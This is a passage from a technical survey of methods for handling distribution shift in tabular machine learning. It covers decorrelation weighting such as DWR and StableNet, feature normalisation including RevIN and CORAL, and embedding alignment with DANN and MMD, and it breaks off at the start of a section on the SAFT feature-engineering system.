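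Decorrelated weighted regression (DWR), which *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020) introduced, minimises the weighted covariances directly:

minimise over w: Σ Cov_w(Xⱼ, Xₖ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of features and, for weights that average 1,

Cov_w(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ xᵢⱼ xᵢₖ − [(1/n) Σ wᵢ xᵢⱼ] [(1/n) Σ wᵢ xᵢₖ]

DWR fits the regression coefficients at the same time as the weights. It also limits the average squared weight, which amounts to setting a minimum effective sample size. If the limit is tight, some correlation remains.

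### Random Fourier features

Two features can have zero covariance and still be dependent. If A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B = A², their covariance is zero, although A determines B. DWR would therefore not correct this dependence.

Transforming both variables can expose the dependence. Since cos(−1) = cos(1), the variables cos(A) and cos(B) are equal for every row and have a correlation of 1. Random Fourier features apply this idea with randomly chosen cosine waves:

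h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

Each random wave has a frequency ω drawn from a standard normal distribution and a phase φ drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. If two variables are independent, every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other. If they are dependent, some pairs of random waves, one applied to each variable, will usually have nonzero covariance.

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses these features in StableNet, a method that decorrelates the embeddings of a neural network. For each pair of embedding dimensions, StableNet calculates the covariances between several waves of the first dimension and several waves of the second, then sums their squares to measure the dependence. Zhang and colleagues consider five waves per dimension enough in practice, which gives 25 covariances per pair. An embedding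 with 512 dimensions has 130,816 pairs.

The waves don't help with binary columns, because two binary variables with zero covariance are already independent. The method also checks only pairs of columns, so it can miss dependence among three or more. For example, if two columns are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match, every pair is independent, but any two columns determine the third.

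### How StableNet trains

Decorrelating an embedding is harder than decorrelating fixed columns, because the embedding changes as the network learns. StableNet therefore alternates between the network and the weights:

1. Give every training row a weight of 1.
2. Update the network to reduce the weighted prediction loss, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Calculate the new embeddings of the rows.
4. Update the weights to reduce the dependence between embedding dimensions, keeping the network fixed. The weights may not be negative and must average 1.
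5. Return to step 2 until training ends.

Networks normally train on batches too small to estimate dependence reliably. StableNet therefore stores running averages of earlier embeddings and row weights and adds them to each batch, but it updates only the current rows' weights. Without these averages, accuracy varied more between runs. The trained network makes predictions without row weights.

The covariance formula is worth checking before implementing the method, because the version that Zhang and colleagues print uses each row's weight twice. For the 100 patients above, with features coded as −1 and 1 and no cosine waves, weights of 0.83 and 1.67 make that covariance zero but leave a correlation of 0.33. The weighted covariance given for DWR uses each weight once and reaches zero at weights of 0.625 and 2.5.

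Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on images whose style, source or background differed between training and test data. PACS contains paintings, cartoons, sketches and photographs, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and NICO shows objects in different surroundings. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Unequal" means that one training domain had five times as many images as each of the others.

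| Dataset | Training domains | Ordinary network | Best rival method | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Unequal | 72.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| VLCS | Unequal | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| NICO | Unequal, and different for each class | 51.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| PACS | Similar sizes | 79.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| VLCS | Similar sizes | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.7 |

StableNet's gain also grew with the strength of the misleading correlation. In a test with handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, it was 0.4 percentage points better than an ordinary network when the backgrounds were random. It was about 9 points better when 95% of each digit's training images shared one type of background and the test images paired those backgrounds with other digits. On NICO, a version of StableNet that removed only linear correlation did worse than the full method.

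These results are from 2021 and come from a small network, ResNet-18. The image setting also favours decorrelation, because a picture of a dog in water contains the dog, which is what the model needs to recognise. Tables often lack a column with the equivalent information.

### What independence guarantees

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, proved what these weights achieve in an ideal case. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features S for which

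E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

so that the other features add nothing to the expected outcome. In the hospital example, the set contains severity but not the scan. The theory assumes covariate shift, test rows from the same range as the training rows, and a positive probability for every combination of feature values. Under these conditions, the set exists, is unique and is sufficient for the best prediction on any such test distribution.

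If the weights make all features fully independent and there are unlimited rows, a weighted linear regression gives a coefficient of zero to every feature outside the minimal stable variable set. This holds even if the true relation is not linear, which explains how the second hospital model could give the scan a coefficient of zero despite fitting a line to a curve. With limited rows or imperfect weights, the coefficients have errors that shrink as the sample grows and the weights improve.

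The guarantee for features inside the set is weaker. Xu and colleagues prove only that some suitable weights give each of these features a non-zero coefficient. If low and high body temperatures raise a patient's risk equally, a straight line fitted to risk against temperature can be flat, and the regression would then treat temperature as irrelevant. Xu and colleagues call such complete failures very rare. A nearly symmetric effect is more plausible, though, and its small coefficient could be hard to distinguish from noise.

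Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the method as feature selection. In their simulations, five of ten features affected the outcome, and two of the other five were correlated with it in the training data. They ranked the features using a regression on 10,000 rows, weighted by DWR or SRDO, then trained a neural network on the top five. Both methods identified the features that affected the outcome more reliably than random forests, XGBoost or the lasso (a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero). SRDO performed better than DWR when the misleading correlations were strong and the true relation was complex.

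If the modeller already knows that the scan has no effect on the stay, dropping its column gives the same line as weighting, 2 S − 0.33, without reducing the effective sample size. Weights are more useful when the modeller doesn't know which columns to drop, or when the unwanted information is spread across an embedding.

### Evidence from tables

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on house sale prices in King County, Washington. They trained linear models on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on houses from six building periods up to 2015. SRDO had the lowest average error and varied least between periods. It did about as well as the other methods in the first two periods and better in the later four. In a second test, they trained on WeChat users in their twenties and predicted which advertisements users in five age groups would like. Shen and colleagues attribute the moderate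 improvement in this test to weaker correlation between the features. All the rival models were linear, so neither test shows whether SRDO would improve on boosted trees.

Shen and colleagues' simulations also show that SRDO can do slightly worse than ordinary regression in small samples. With ten features in correlated pairs (ρ = 0.9) and 500 training rows, SRDO's average test error was 1.385, compared with 1.382 for ordinary regression. With 10,000 rows, SRDO's error fell to 1.269, while ordinary regression's was 1.574. The source of this gain is unclear, because the bias they describe adding to the outcome is a linear function of the features. With enough rows, weighted and unweighted regression should both absorb it into the same coefficients.

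Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models*, applied StableNet's weighting to two social surveys that record people's happiness on a five-point scale. They wanted to remove the influence of selected training rows without retraining the network. After removing 1,000 rows, their method was 55.0% accurate on the European survey and 50.8% on the Chinese one, about 4 and 2 points above the best rival removal method. Retraining from scratch was still slightly better, at 55.4% and 51.6%. They simulated the shift by assigning some test rows to the wrong class, so the result is only weak evidence about how decorrelation performs under covariate shift.

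A more recent method, the Tabular Representation Corrector (TRC), uses orthogonality for a different purpose. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector*, attach it to a trained tabular network whose parameters stay fixed. TRC first estimates and subtracts an error in each row's embedding. It then rewrites the embedding z as a mixture of a few learned vectors, ten by default:

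z′ = r₁β₁ + r₂β₂ + … + r₁₀β₁₀

A penalty pushes the cosine between each pair of vectors β towards zero, which stops the ten vectors from becoming copies of each other. The penalty does not make the mixing weights r independent across rows, so r can still contain a correlation between two causes of the outcome.

Ye and colleagues report that TRC gave an average relative improvement of about 5.1% across 13 networks and nine datasets. Weak networks gained the most. On a power plant dataset, TRC reduced one network's error from 11.79 to 6.88, but reduced the error of the much stronger FT-Transformer only from 3.71 to 3.65.

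In an experiment with a simple network, adding the orthogonality penalty to the rest of TRC changed the results by less than 1% on seven datasets. The two larger gains came from the smallest datasets, with 690 and 908 rows. On the 690-row dataset, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.1%, which is about three more correct predictions on the 138 test rows.

These results don't measure robustness to distribution shift, because Ye and colleagues split each dataset into training, validation and test rows without introducing a shift. They use "representation shift" to mean that noise in a row's features moves its embedding away from the ideal position. They also found that networks whose embeddings spread their variation evenly over many directions often made worse predictions. Decorrelating all dimensions and giving them equal variance would produce this even spread.

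Decorrelation weights also form part of Shift-Aware Feature Transformation, which has its own section below, and the benchmarks of real shifts include DWR.

### Correlated causes and shrinking samples

Many features are correlated for good reason. Older people tend to have higher blood pressure, and both age and blood pressure can affect the risk of a stroke. If this correlation also holds in the test data, removing it makes the model fit unusual patients better and common ones worse. The method computes the weights without using the outcome, so it removes harmless correlations along with harmful ones.

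According to *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025), DWR and SRDO both reduce the effective sample size more than necessary because they decorrelate all features, including those that truly affect the outcome, which are often strongly correlated with each other. An alternative method uses the outcome to learn more selective weights, but it is slow because it repeats several steps in sequence.

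The loss can be severe. For a pair of balanced binary columns with correlation ρ, the weights that make them independent leave an effective sample size of n(1 − ρ²). With several such pairs, each independent of the others, the factors multiply. The table shows what remains of 100,000 rows:

| Correlated pairs | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 62,400 | 10,700 |
| 10 | 38,900 | 1,150 |
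| 20 | 15,200 | 13 |

At a correlation of 0.9, five pairs of features reduce the effective sample size from 100,000 rows to about 25. The loss can be worse for normally distributed features. If SRDO's density ratio were exact, the average squared weight for two such features would be infinite at any correlation of 0.5 or more. Shen and colleagues' error bound includes the same trade-off. Its first part, the error from misspecification, falls as the features become less correlated. Its second part grows with the square root of the average squared weight and shrinks only with more rows.

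Some columns stay dependent however the rows are weighted. If a table has one column for each blood group, each patient has a 1 in exactly one of them, so knowing one column gives information about the others. A total and its parts are dependent in the same way. These tables violate the theory's assumption that every combination of values is possible. Treating blood group as a single categorical variable and removing redundant columns would avoid the most obvious cases.

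Like importance weights, decorrelation weights can lose their effect in a network that fits every training row. Updating them during training, as StableNet does, may not prevent this.

### Missing causes and changed effects

Decorrelation can separate a cause from its stand-in only if the table contains both. If the hospital does not record severity, the scan is the best evidence of it, and the expected stay depends on the scan. The scan then belongs to the minimal stable variable set, and a weighted regression will keep using it. If doctors change their scanning policy, the model fails in the same way as the earlier one based on blood tests.

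Decorrelation also cannot correct for a change in the effect of a recorded cause. Suppose a new treatment shortens the extra stay of severe patients from four days to two, while scans follow the same pattern as in training. The original hospital model's error rises from 0.16 to 1.17, and the decorrelated model's from 0.22 to 1.11. The errors are now similar because both models learned the old effect of severity.

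## Normalising features so that training and test data match

Normalising a feature usually means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The effect on distribution shift depends on which rows supply these statistics. Using the same statistics for the training and test data leaves the shift as it was, while computing them separately for each dataset removes differences between the two, including some that the model needs.

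### Shared and separate scaling

Let μ_P and σ_P be the mean and standard deviation of a column in the training rows, and μ_Q and σ_Q those in the test rows. Shared scaling uses the training statistics for every row:

z = (x − μ_P) / σ_P

Separate scaling does the same for the training rows but gives the test rows their own statistics:

z = (x − μ_Q) / σ_Q

Shared scaling is standard practice because it puts columns with different units on a comparable scale, which helps neural networks train. It does not align the training and test data, so a test mean that is two training standard deviations above the training mean stays that far above it after scaling. Separate scaling gives each column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both datasets. Separate scaling can happen by accident if the code recalculates the statistics for each new batch of rows.

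Two hypothetical cases show when scaling the training and test data separately helps. In the first, a laboratory changes its glucose units from mg/dL to mmol/L, which divides every value by about 18, while the patients stay the same. In the second, the units stay the same but the test patients are older.

| | Glucose in new units | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean and standard deviation | 100 and 20 mg/dL | 40 and 10 years |
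| Test mean and standard deviation | 5.56 and 1.11 mmol/L | 60 and 10 years |
| One test patient | 7.78 mmol/L (140 mg/dL) | 60 years old |
| z with shared scaling | −4.6 | 2 |
| z with separate scaling | 2 | 0 |
| Correct z | 2 | 2 |

Shared scaling turns a high glucose reading into an impossibly low one. Scaling the test data separately corrects this exactly, because dividing by 18 changes the values, their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor. Separate scaling also corrects any other change from x to a + bx with b above zero. With few test rows, the correction is only approximate. For example, the mean of 25 rows has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. If the modeller knows about the new units, multiplying by 18 is better because it needs no estimate and works for a single patient.

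Separate scaling harms predictions for the older patients, because the model treats a 60-year-old as a 40-year-old. Suppose patients stay in hospital for 0.1 days per year of age, so that a 40-year-old stays four days and a 60-year-old six. A linear model predicts both stays correctly with shared scaling, but with separate scaling its prediction is two days too short for every test patient. The original data contained only covariate shift, which did not harm this model. Separate scaling turned it into concept shift, because z = 0 now corresponds to a stay of four days in the training data and six days in the test data.

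Separate scaling also hides the shift from the tests described earlier, because the scaled columns have the same mean and variance in training and test data. A modeller should therefore look for shifts before scaling.

### What scaling does to trees

A decision tree sends a row left or right depending on whether a feature is below a threshold. Shared scaling changes the values and the thresholds together, so if the mean age is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, the split "age ≤ 50" becomes "z ≤ 1" and the same rows go left. Random forests and boosted trees therefore make the same predictions with or without shared scaling, apart from rounding errors.

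Other strictly increasing transformations, such as logarithms, also preserve the order of the rows, so the tree can divide the training rows in the same way. A few test rows may still change sides, because many programs place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values. If those values are 10 and 20, the threshold is 15 on the original scale, but the midpoint of their logarithms corresponds to 14.1. A test value of 14.5 therefore goes left in the tree trained on the original values and right in the tree trained on their logarithms.

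Separate scaling does change a tree's predictions. In the older population, "z ≤ 1" means "age ≤ 70". If ages are normally distributed, 68% of the test patients are between 50 and 70, and the tree now sends all of them down the branch for people aged 50 or younger. In the glucose case, the uncorrected tree sends every test patient down the branch for low glucose, and separate scaling corrects this, as it does for a linear model.

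### Quantile matching and columns with two values

Quantile matching replaces each test value with the training value of the same rank:

x → F_P⁻¹(F_Q(x))

F_Q(x) is the share of test rows with a value of at most x, and F_P⁻¹ gives the training value with that share of training rows at or below it. Each test value is replaced by the training value of the same rank, so the test median becomes the training median. This corrects any change in measurement that keeps values in the same order, such as a new machine that reads high values too low. Separate scaling would correct the mean and variance in that case but leave individual values wrong. Quantile matching needs more test rows than separate scaling, especially to match extreme values, and it makes the same mistake in the age example.

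This kind of alignment can be crude, as in a column with only two values. Suppose that 20% of the training patients smoke and 40% of the test patients do. To make the two columns match exactly, the modeller would have to relabel half the smokers in the test data as non-smokers. Scaling the training and test data separately also changes the column's meaning, but less obviously. A smoker has a z of 2 in the training data but only 1.22 in the test data. A linear model therefore treats a smoker in the test data as 69% of a smoker, and a non-smoker as −13% of one.

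### Batch normalisation

Many neural networks also normalise the values that they compute internally. Batch normalisation takes the output h of one unit for a small batch of rows and calculates

γ (h − μ_B) / σ_B + β

where μ_B and σ_B are the mean and standard deviation of h in the batch, and the network learns γ and β during training. At prediction time, as Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, explain, the network normally uses running averages of the statistics from the training batches. This is shared scaling inside the network, so a shift passes through it unchanged.

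Recomputing batch normalisation's statistics on the test rows scales the training and test data separately. The network keeps its learned parameters, but each normalised unit has the same mean and variance on the test data as in training. This may correct a measurement change that affects many columns at once, even one the modeller has not identified. It can also remove real differences. If a unit responds to the severity of illness and the test patients are sicker, the recomputed statistics make their average severity look the same as that of the training patients.

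Recomputing the statistics also makes the prediction for one patient depend on the others in the batch. A moderately ill patient looks severely ill among healthy patients and mildly ill in a batch from intensive care. Recomputing statistics is a form of test-time adaptation, which a later section covers.

### Forecasts that can be converted back

Some tables contain the recent history of the quantity to predict, such as a shop's sales over the past 12 months as features and its sales next month as the outcome. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced a normalisation for such forecasts called RevIN. It scales each series by its own statistics and then reverses the scaling on the forecast. For a window x of past values with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x, the steps are

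x̃ = α (x − μ_x) / σ_x + β

ŷ = σ_x (f(x̃) − β) / α + μ_x

where f is the forecasting model and α and β are learned numbers shared by all series. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is ordinary scaling followed by its inverse.

Suppose a model is trained on windows such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where the next value is 6. This window has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.58, so the scaled outcome is (6 − 3)/1.58, or 1.90. The window 101 to 105 has the same scaled values, so the model again predicts 1.90. Multiplying by 1.58 and adding the window's mean of 103 gives the correct forecast, 106. A tree trained on the unscaled values could not predict anything above its highest training outcome.

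Converting the output back makes sense here because the outcome is a later value of the same series, with the same units and probably a similar level. The published code for *RevIN* (2022) therefore requires the input and output to have the same number of features. The output can't be converted back in the length-of-stay example, because 60 years subtracted from a patient's age can't be added to a predicted stay in days.

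Kim and colleagues reported that RevIN improved forecasts significantly on several real datasets. Berthelier and colleagues tested it on the transformer PatchTST, using series and dates that the model had not seen in training. The table gives the mean squared error for some of their settings. In the last column, the training loss compares scaled forecasts with scaled outcomes:

| Dataset | Past steps, forecast steps | Shared scaling | RevIN | RevIN with loss on scaled values |
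|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168, 24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504, 504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 168, 24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504, 504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Traffic | 168, 24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504, 504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |

RevIN reduced the error on electricity use by about 95% but increased it on road traffic by 12% to 18%. The traffic series were already similar to each other and stable over time, and scaling each window separately made the training and test windows less alike. Removing α and β made almost no difference on any dataset. Calculating the loss on scaled values helped most on the electricity data. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that this gives small and large customers equal weight in training.

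Scaling by window also discards the level of the series, which can matter for the forecast. If a reservoir's level rises by one unit a day until it is full at 100 units, the windows 46 to 50 and 96 to 100 look identical after scaling. The next value is 51 in the first case and 100 in the second, but the model forecasts a rise in both. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that the model needs some access to the original statistics.

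Outliers are another problem, because a few extreme values can dominate a window's mean and standard deviation. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, added RevIN to a simple linear forecaster. On one electricity dataset, its mean squared error for a 96-step forecast rose from 13.3 to 104.0. The mean absolute error only doubled, which suggests that a few very bad forecasts caused most of the increase in squared error. On exchange rates, RevIN helped slightly at 96 steps but more than doubled the squared error at 720. On another dataset, ETTh2, it reduced the error at three of four forecast lengths.

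The two electricity results conflict, and data cleaning may explain part of the difference. Fu and Yang measured outliers by the ratio of the standard deviation to the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). This ratio is about 1.5 for normally distributed values, but its average on their electricity data was more than 100 million. An average this high requires windows in which most values are almost identical. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows because dividing by a standard deviation near zero makes the scaled values extremely large. The two studies also used different forecasting models.

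Fu and Yang then replaced the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a multiple of the median absolute deviation. This reduced the 96-step error on electricity to 12.9, slightly below the error without RevIN, and gave the best average rank across their datasets. It did not solve the problem on exchange rates, where the error at 720 steps was 0.80, compared with 0.35 without scaling by window. Both versions assume that a series' past statistics also describe its future, which is not true when the series changes abruptly. Fu and Yang also tried choosing a normalisation method based on how often a dataset changed abruptly, but this did worse than using the median for every dataset.

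### Matching covariances with CORAL

Separate scaling treats each column on its own, so correlations can still differ. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed correlation alignment (CORAL), which also matches the covariances. Let C_P and C_Q be the covariance matrices of the training and test features. After both sets have been centred, CORAL looks for the matrix A that minimises

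‖ Aᵀ C_P A − C_Q ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If C_P is invertible, the solution is

A = C_P^(−1/2) C_Q^(1/2)

The first factor removes the correlations from the training rows, and the second gives them the correlations of the test rows. The modeller multiplies each training row by A, trains any model on the transformed rows with their original outcomes, and applies that model to the unchanged test rows.

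In an earlier example, two columns with variance 1 had a correlation of 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test data. CORAL makes the covariances equal by moving a training row at (1, 1) to (1/3, 1/3) and a row at (1, −1) to (3, −3). Suppose the outcome is the sum of the two columns in both datasets. The row now at (1/3, 1/3) still has an outcome of 2, so a linear model trained on the moved rows learns to predict three times the sum. Its mean squared error on the test data is 1.6, whereas a linear model trained on the original rows would make no error.

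Matching covariances also can't identify every change in measurement. If a faulty export swaps two columns that have the same variance, their covariance matrix stays the same, so CORAL changes nothing even though every row is wrong.

Sun and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of both matrices to keep the calculation stable. For columns with variance 1, this weakens the alignment a lot. In the example, the correlation falls only from 0.8 to about 0.25, while the target is −0.8. But their image results were much the same when they added a smaller number or nothing.

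Sun and colleagues trained linear classifiers and measured their average accuracy on new domains:

| Task | Number of shifts | No adaptation | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, hand-designed features | 12 | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| Photographs, features from a fine-tuned network | 6 | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| Product reviews, word counts | 4 | 76.7% | 78.0% |

CORAL's gain varied widely between shifts. It raised accuracy from 56.4% to 85.9% on one pair of photograph collections, but by only 1.3 percentage points on the word counts, which most resemble an ordinary table. On the word counts, kernel mean matching, which reweights the training rows, did almost as well at 77.8%, while three other alignment methods did worse than no adaptation. Sun and colleagues suggest that CORAL gains less on word counts because they are less correlated than image features. A table with weakly correlated columns may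 also gain little.

### Learning embeddings that match

CORAL applies a fixed calculation to existing features. A neural network can instead learn an embedding that has a similar distribution in the training and test data, with a loss of the form

average prediction loss on training rows + λ × distance between the embeddings

The distance requires no test outcomes. Deep CORAL uses the difference between covariance matrices, for which *Domain Adaptation for Real-World Single View 3D Reconstruction* (2021) gives the formula

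‖ C_P − C_Q ‖² / (4d²)

where C_P and C_Q are now covariances of embeddings with d dimensions. For the two columns with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, this is 0.32.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the distance that kernel mean matching minimises, but between embeddings and with equal weights on all rows:

‖ (1/n) Σ Φ(zᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(z′ⱼ) ‖²

where zᵢ and z′ⱼ are the embeddings of the n training and m test rows. Training reduces this distance by changing the embedding. The choice of Φ determines which differences count. Sun and colleagues point out that a kernel based on squares and products makes MMD similar to CORAL. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

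A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) measures the difference between training and test embeddings with a domain classifier, which learns to tell training rows from test rows. The rest of the network learns to predict the training outcomes while making the two sets of rows harder to tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains both parts in one run by placing a gradient reversal layer between the embedding and the domain classifier. This layer leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so the updates make the training and test embeddings more alike instead of easier to separate.

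Sun and colleagues compared CORAL with published results for ReverseGrad, an early form of DANN, and for DAN, a network that uses MMD. On the three shifts between photograph collections that all of them covered, average accuracy was 85.9% for CORAL, 85.0% for ReverseGrad, 84.9% for DAN and 82.3% for a fine-tuned network without adaptation. CORAL had the highest average only because of one easy shift, on which the unadapted network was already 99.1% accurate. On the hardest shift, CORAL was about five percentage points less accurate than ReverseGrad.

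These methods can also align several training domains with each other when no test rows are available. Gardner and colleagues use DANN, Deep CORAL and MMD this way in their benchmark, covered in a later section. Most of the early evidence comes from images, and Cai and Ye suggest that shifts in tabular data may be more complex and varied.

### When matching embeddings raises the test error

A network can match its training and test embeddings perfectly by giving every row the same embedding, but it would then predict the training outcomes badly. Contrary to the usual hope, matching embeddings and a low training error do not together ensure a low test error, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

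Their counterexample has one feature, x. In the training data, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 if x is above −0.5. In the test data, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 if x is below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right for every row in both datasets.

Now suppose the embedding adds 1 to each training value and subtracts 1 from each test value. Both sets are then uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But a training row at −0.25, whose outcome is 1, and a test row at 1.75, whose outcome is 0, both end up at 0.75. Any model gives them the same prediction, so it gets one of them wrong. The same is true at every other point, so a model with no training errors gets every test row wrong. Apart from a constant, this embedding only subtracts each dataset's own mean, as separate scaling does.

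Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error:

test error ≤ training error + distance between the distributions + disagreement between the outcome relations

The last term measures how often rows with the same embedding have different outcomes in the two datasets. It is zero for the original features under covariate shift, but alignment can increase it while reducing the distance. DANN did this in the satellite-image experiment described earlier. The modeller can't see the increase without test labels. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the same point about a similar term in an older bound.

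When outcome shares differ between the training and test data, matching the embeddings makes some errors unavoidable. If the embeddings have the same distribution in both datasets, any model that uses only them predicts each outcome at the same rate in both. Suppose 2% of training patients and 10% of test patients have sepsis, and a model makes no errors on the training data. It flags 2% of patients in each dataset, so it misses at least eight of every ten septic patients in the test data. In general, the training and test error rates of such a classifier add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 8 percentage points here.

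Zhao and colleagues prove a related lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

training error + test error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the outcome shares, and d_Z is the same distance between the embedding distributions. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Better alignment reduces d_Z, which raises the minimum total error. With perfect alignment, the bound for the sepsis example is 1.1 percentage points, well below the 8 points from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

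They then trained DANN on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, which contained the digits in different proportions. In all four transfers between collections, test accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept rising. They saw the same pattern on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. Ordinary overfitting could also cause a late decline, so these curves are consistent with the theory but do not prove it. Whatever the cause, a modeller without test labels would not know when to stop training.

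*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a follow-up from 2020, proposes matching embeddings within each outcome class. This would align septic patients in the training data with those in the test data, and do the same for patients without sepsis. The overall distributions can still differ, as they should when sepsis becomes more common. Because the test outcomes are unknown, any method of this kind has to infer something about them from unlabelled rows.

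### Telling a measurement change from a population change

The two cases at the start of this section suggest that the right normalisation depends on whether the measurement or the population has changed. If the same patient on the same day would get different values in the two datasets, the measurement has changed, and the modeller should convert the test values to the training scale. If the patient would get the same value, the population has changed, and the modeller should keep the training mean and standard deviation for all rows. Importance weighting may then help if the model performs badly on the kinds of patients that have become more common.

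The best evidence comes from measuring the same blood samples with both methods. Without such pairs, records of units, machines and software versions are the first place to look, followed by the data:

| Evidence | Suggests a measurement change | Suggests a population change |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A jump on the day a machine or a form changed | A gradual drift, or a jump when admission rules changed |
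| Size | A known conversion factor, such as 18 | No known conversion fits |
| Related columns | They stay the same | They move too, as blood pressure does with age |
| Patients who are alike in other columns | Their values differ between the datasets | Their values agree |

None of the clues in the table is conclusive. Patients who look alike may differ in something the table does not record. The shape of the distribution can also mislead. In the age example, every quantile rises by exactly 20 years, as it would if a faulty program had added 20 to each age.

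Both kinds of change can happen together. Suppose the laboratory changes its units and the new patients also have higher glucose, so that the test mean is 6.67 mmol/L. Multiplying by 18 gives 120 mg/dL, which is 20 above the training mean. That difference is real, and the model should use it. Scaling the training and test data separately would remove it along with the change of units, and the model would treat a patient at 120 mg/dL as if they were at 100.

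A modeller with training data from several hospitals can also test the choice directly. They leave out one hospital at a time, train one model with shared scaling and another with each hospital scaled by its own statistics, and compare the models' errors on the hospital left out. If separate scaling consistently gives lower errors, the hospitals probably differ more in how they measure than in whom they treat. The result may not hold for a new hospital whose patients are much older than those at all the others. It can also vary by column, so glucose and age are worth testing separately.

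## A method that combines all three: Shift-Aware Feature Transformation

*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Shift-Aware Feature Transformation (SAFT), an automated feature engineering system that combines reweighting, decorrelation and normalisation. SAFT is designed to find combinations of columns, such as ratios and products, that remain useful when the test data have shifted. It outputs a list of formulas for new columns, which can be used to train any tabular model.

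SAFT has three defences against shift, which act at different points:

| Defence | What it changes | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation weights | How much each candidate feature set counts when SAFT learns to predict scores | Training rows |
| Flatness-aware search | Which feature set SAFT chooses | Training rows |
| Normalisation | The values in each column | Training and test rows |

### Collecting feature sets and their scores

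SAFT first collects examples of good and bad feature sets using three reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In each step, one agent picks a column, another picks an operation such as addition or division, and the third picks a second column. SAFT adds the resulting column to the current feature set, trains a model on it, and rewards the agents according to how much the model's score rises. The agents choose mostly at random at first and rely more on experience later.

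The agents run for 512 episodes of ten steps, and SAFT keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring feature sets. If each step yields one feature set, SAFT keeps 5,000 of 5,120, so the collection includes many poor ones. Ying and colleagues want this variety because the next stage has to learn what makes a feature set succeed or fail.

SAFT writes each formula with the operation after its inputs, so (f₁ + f₂)/f₃ becomes f₁ f₂ + f₃ /. This notation needs no brackets, which is useful because a single wrong bracket could make a generated sequence invalid. *Reinforcement-Enhanced Autoregressive Feature Transformation* (2023) uses the same notation in MOAT, an earlier system with a similar design but no defences against shift.

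### Learning to predict a feature set's score

Three neural networks then learn from the collected examples. The encoder turns a feature set into an embedding. It treats the set as a graph, links the most similar 5% of feature pairs, and combines information from linked features. The evaluator predicts the feature set's score from the embedding, and the decoder writes the formulas back out, one symbol at a time. All three train together to minimise

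Σ rₙ (pₙ − p̂ₙ)² + γ L_rec

where pₙ is the measured score of feature set n, p̂ₙ is the evaluator's prediction and rₙ is the weight of that feature set. L_rec measures how badly the decoder reproduces the formulas, and γ sets how much this counts.

SAFT chooses weights that make the embedding dimensions less dependent on one another, in almost the same way as StableNet, and SAFT's printed covariance formula has the same error. But SAFT applies each weight to a candidate feature set, rather than to a training row as StableNet does, so the patients or borrowers in the table all count equally.

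Such weights could help the evaluator score new feature combinations more accurately. Suppose most feature sets that contain the debt-to-income ratio also contain the product of age and income. The evaluator then can't learn which of the two raises the score. Giving more weight to the feature sets that contain only one of them separates the two effects.

But the weights can't identify which features will fail after a shift, because every score comes from the training data. Suppose a feature set based on the number of blood tests scores 0.80 in the training hospital but would score 0.60 in a new one, while a set based on measured severity scores 0.78 in both. An accurate evaluator would predict 0.80 and 0.78, whatever the weights, so the search would choose the blood-test set. Ying and colleagues say that the weights suppress spurious relationships, but the scores contain no information about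 which relationships will fail after a shift.

### Searching for a flat optimum

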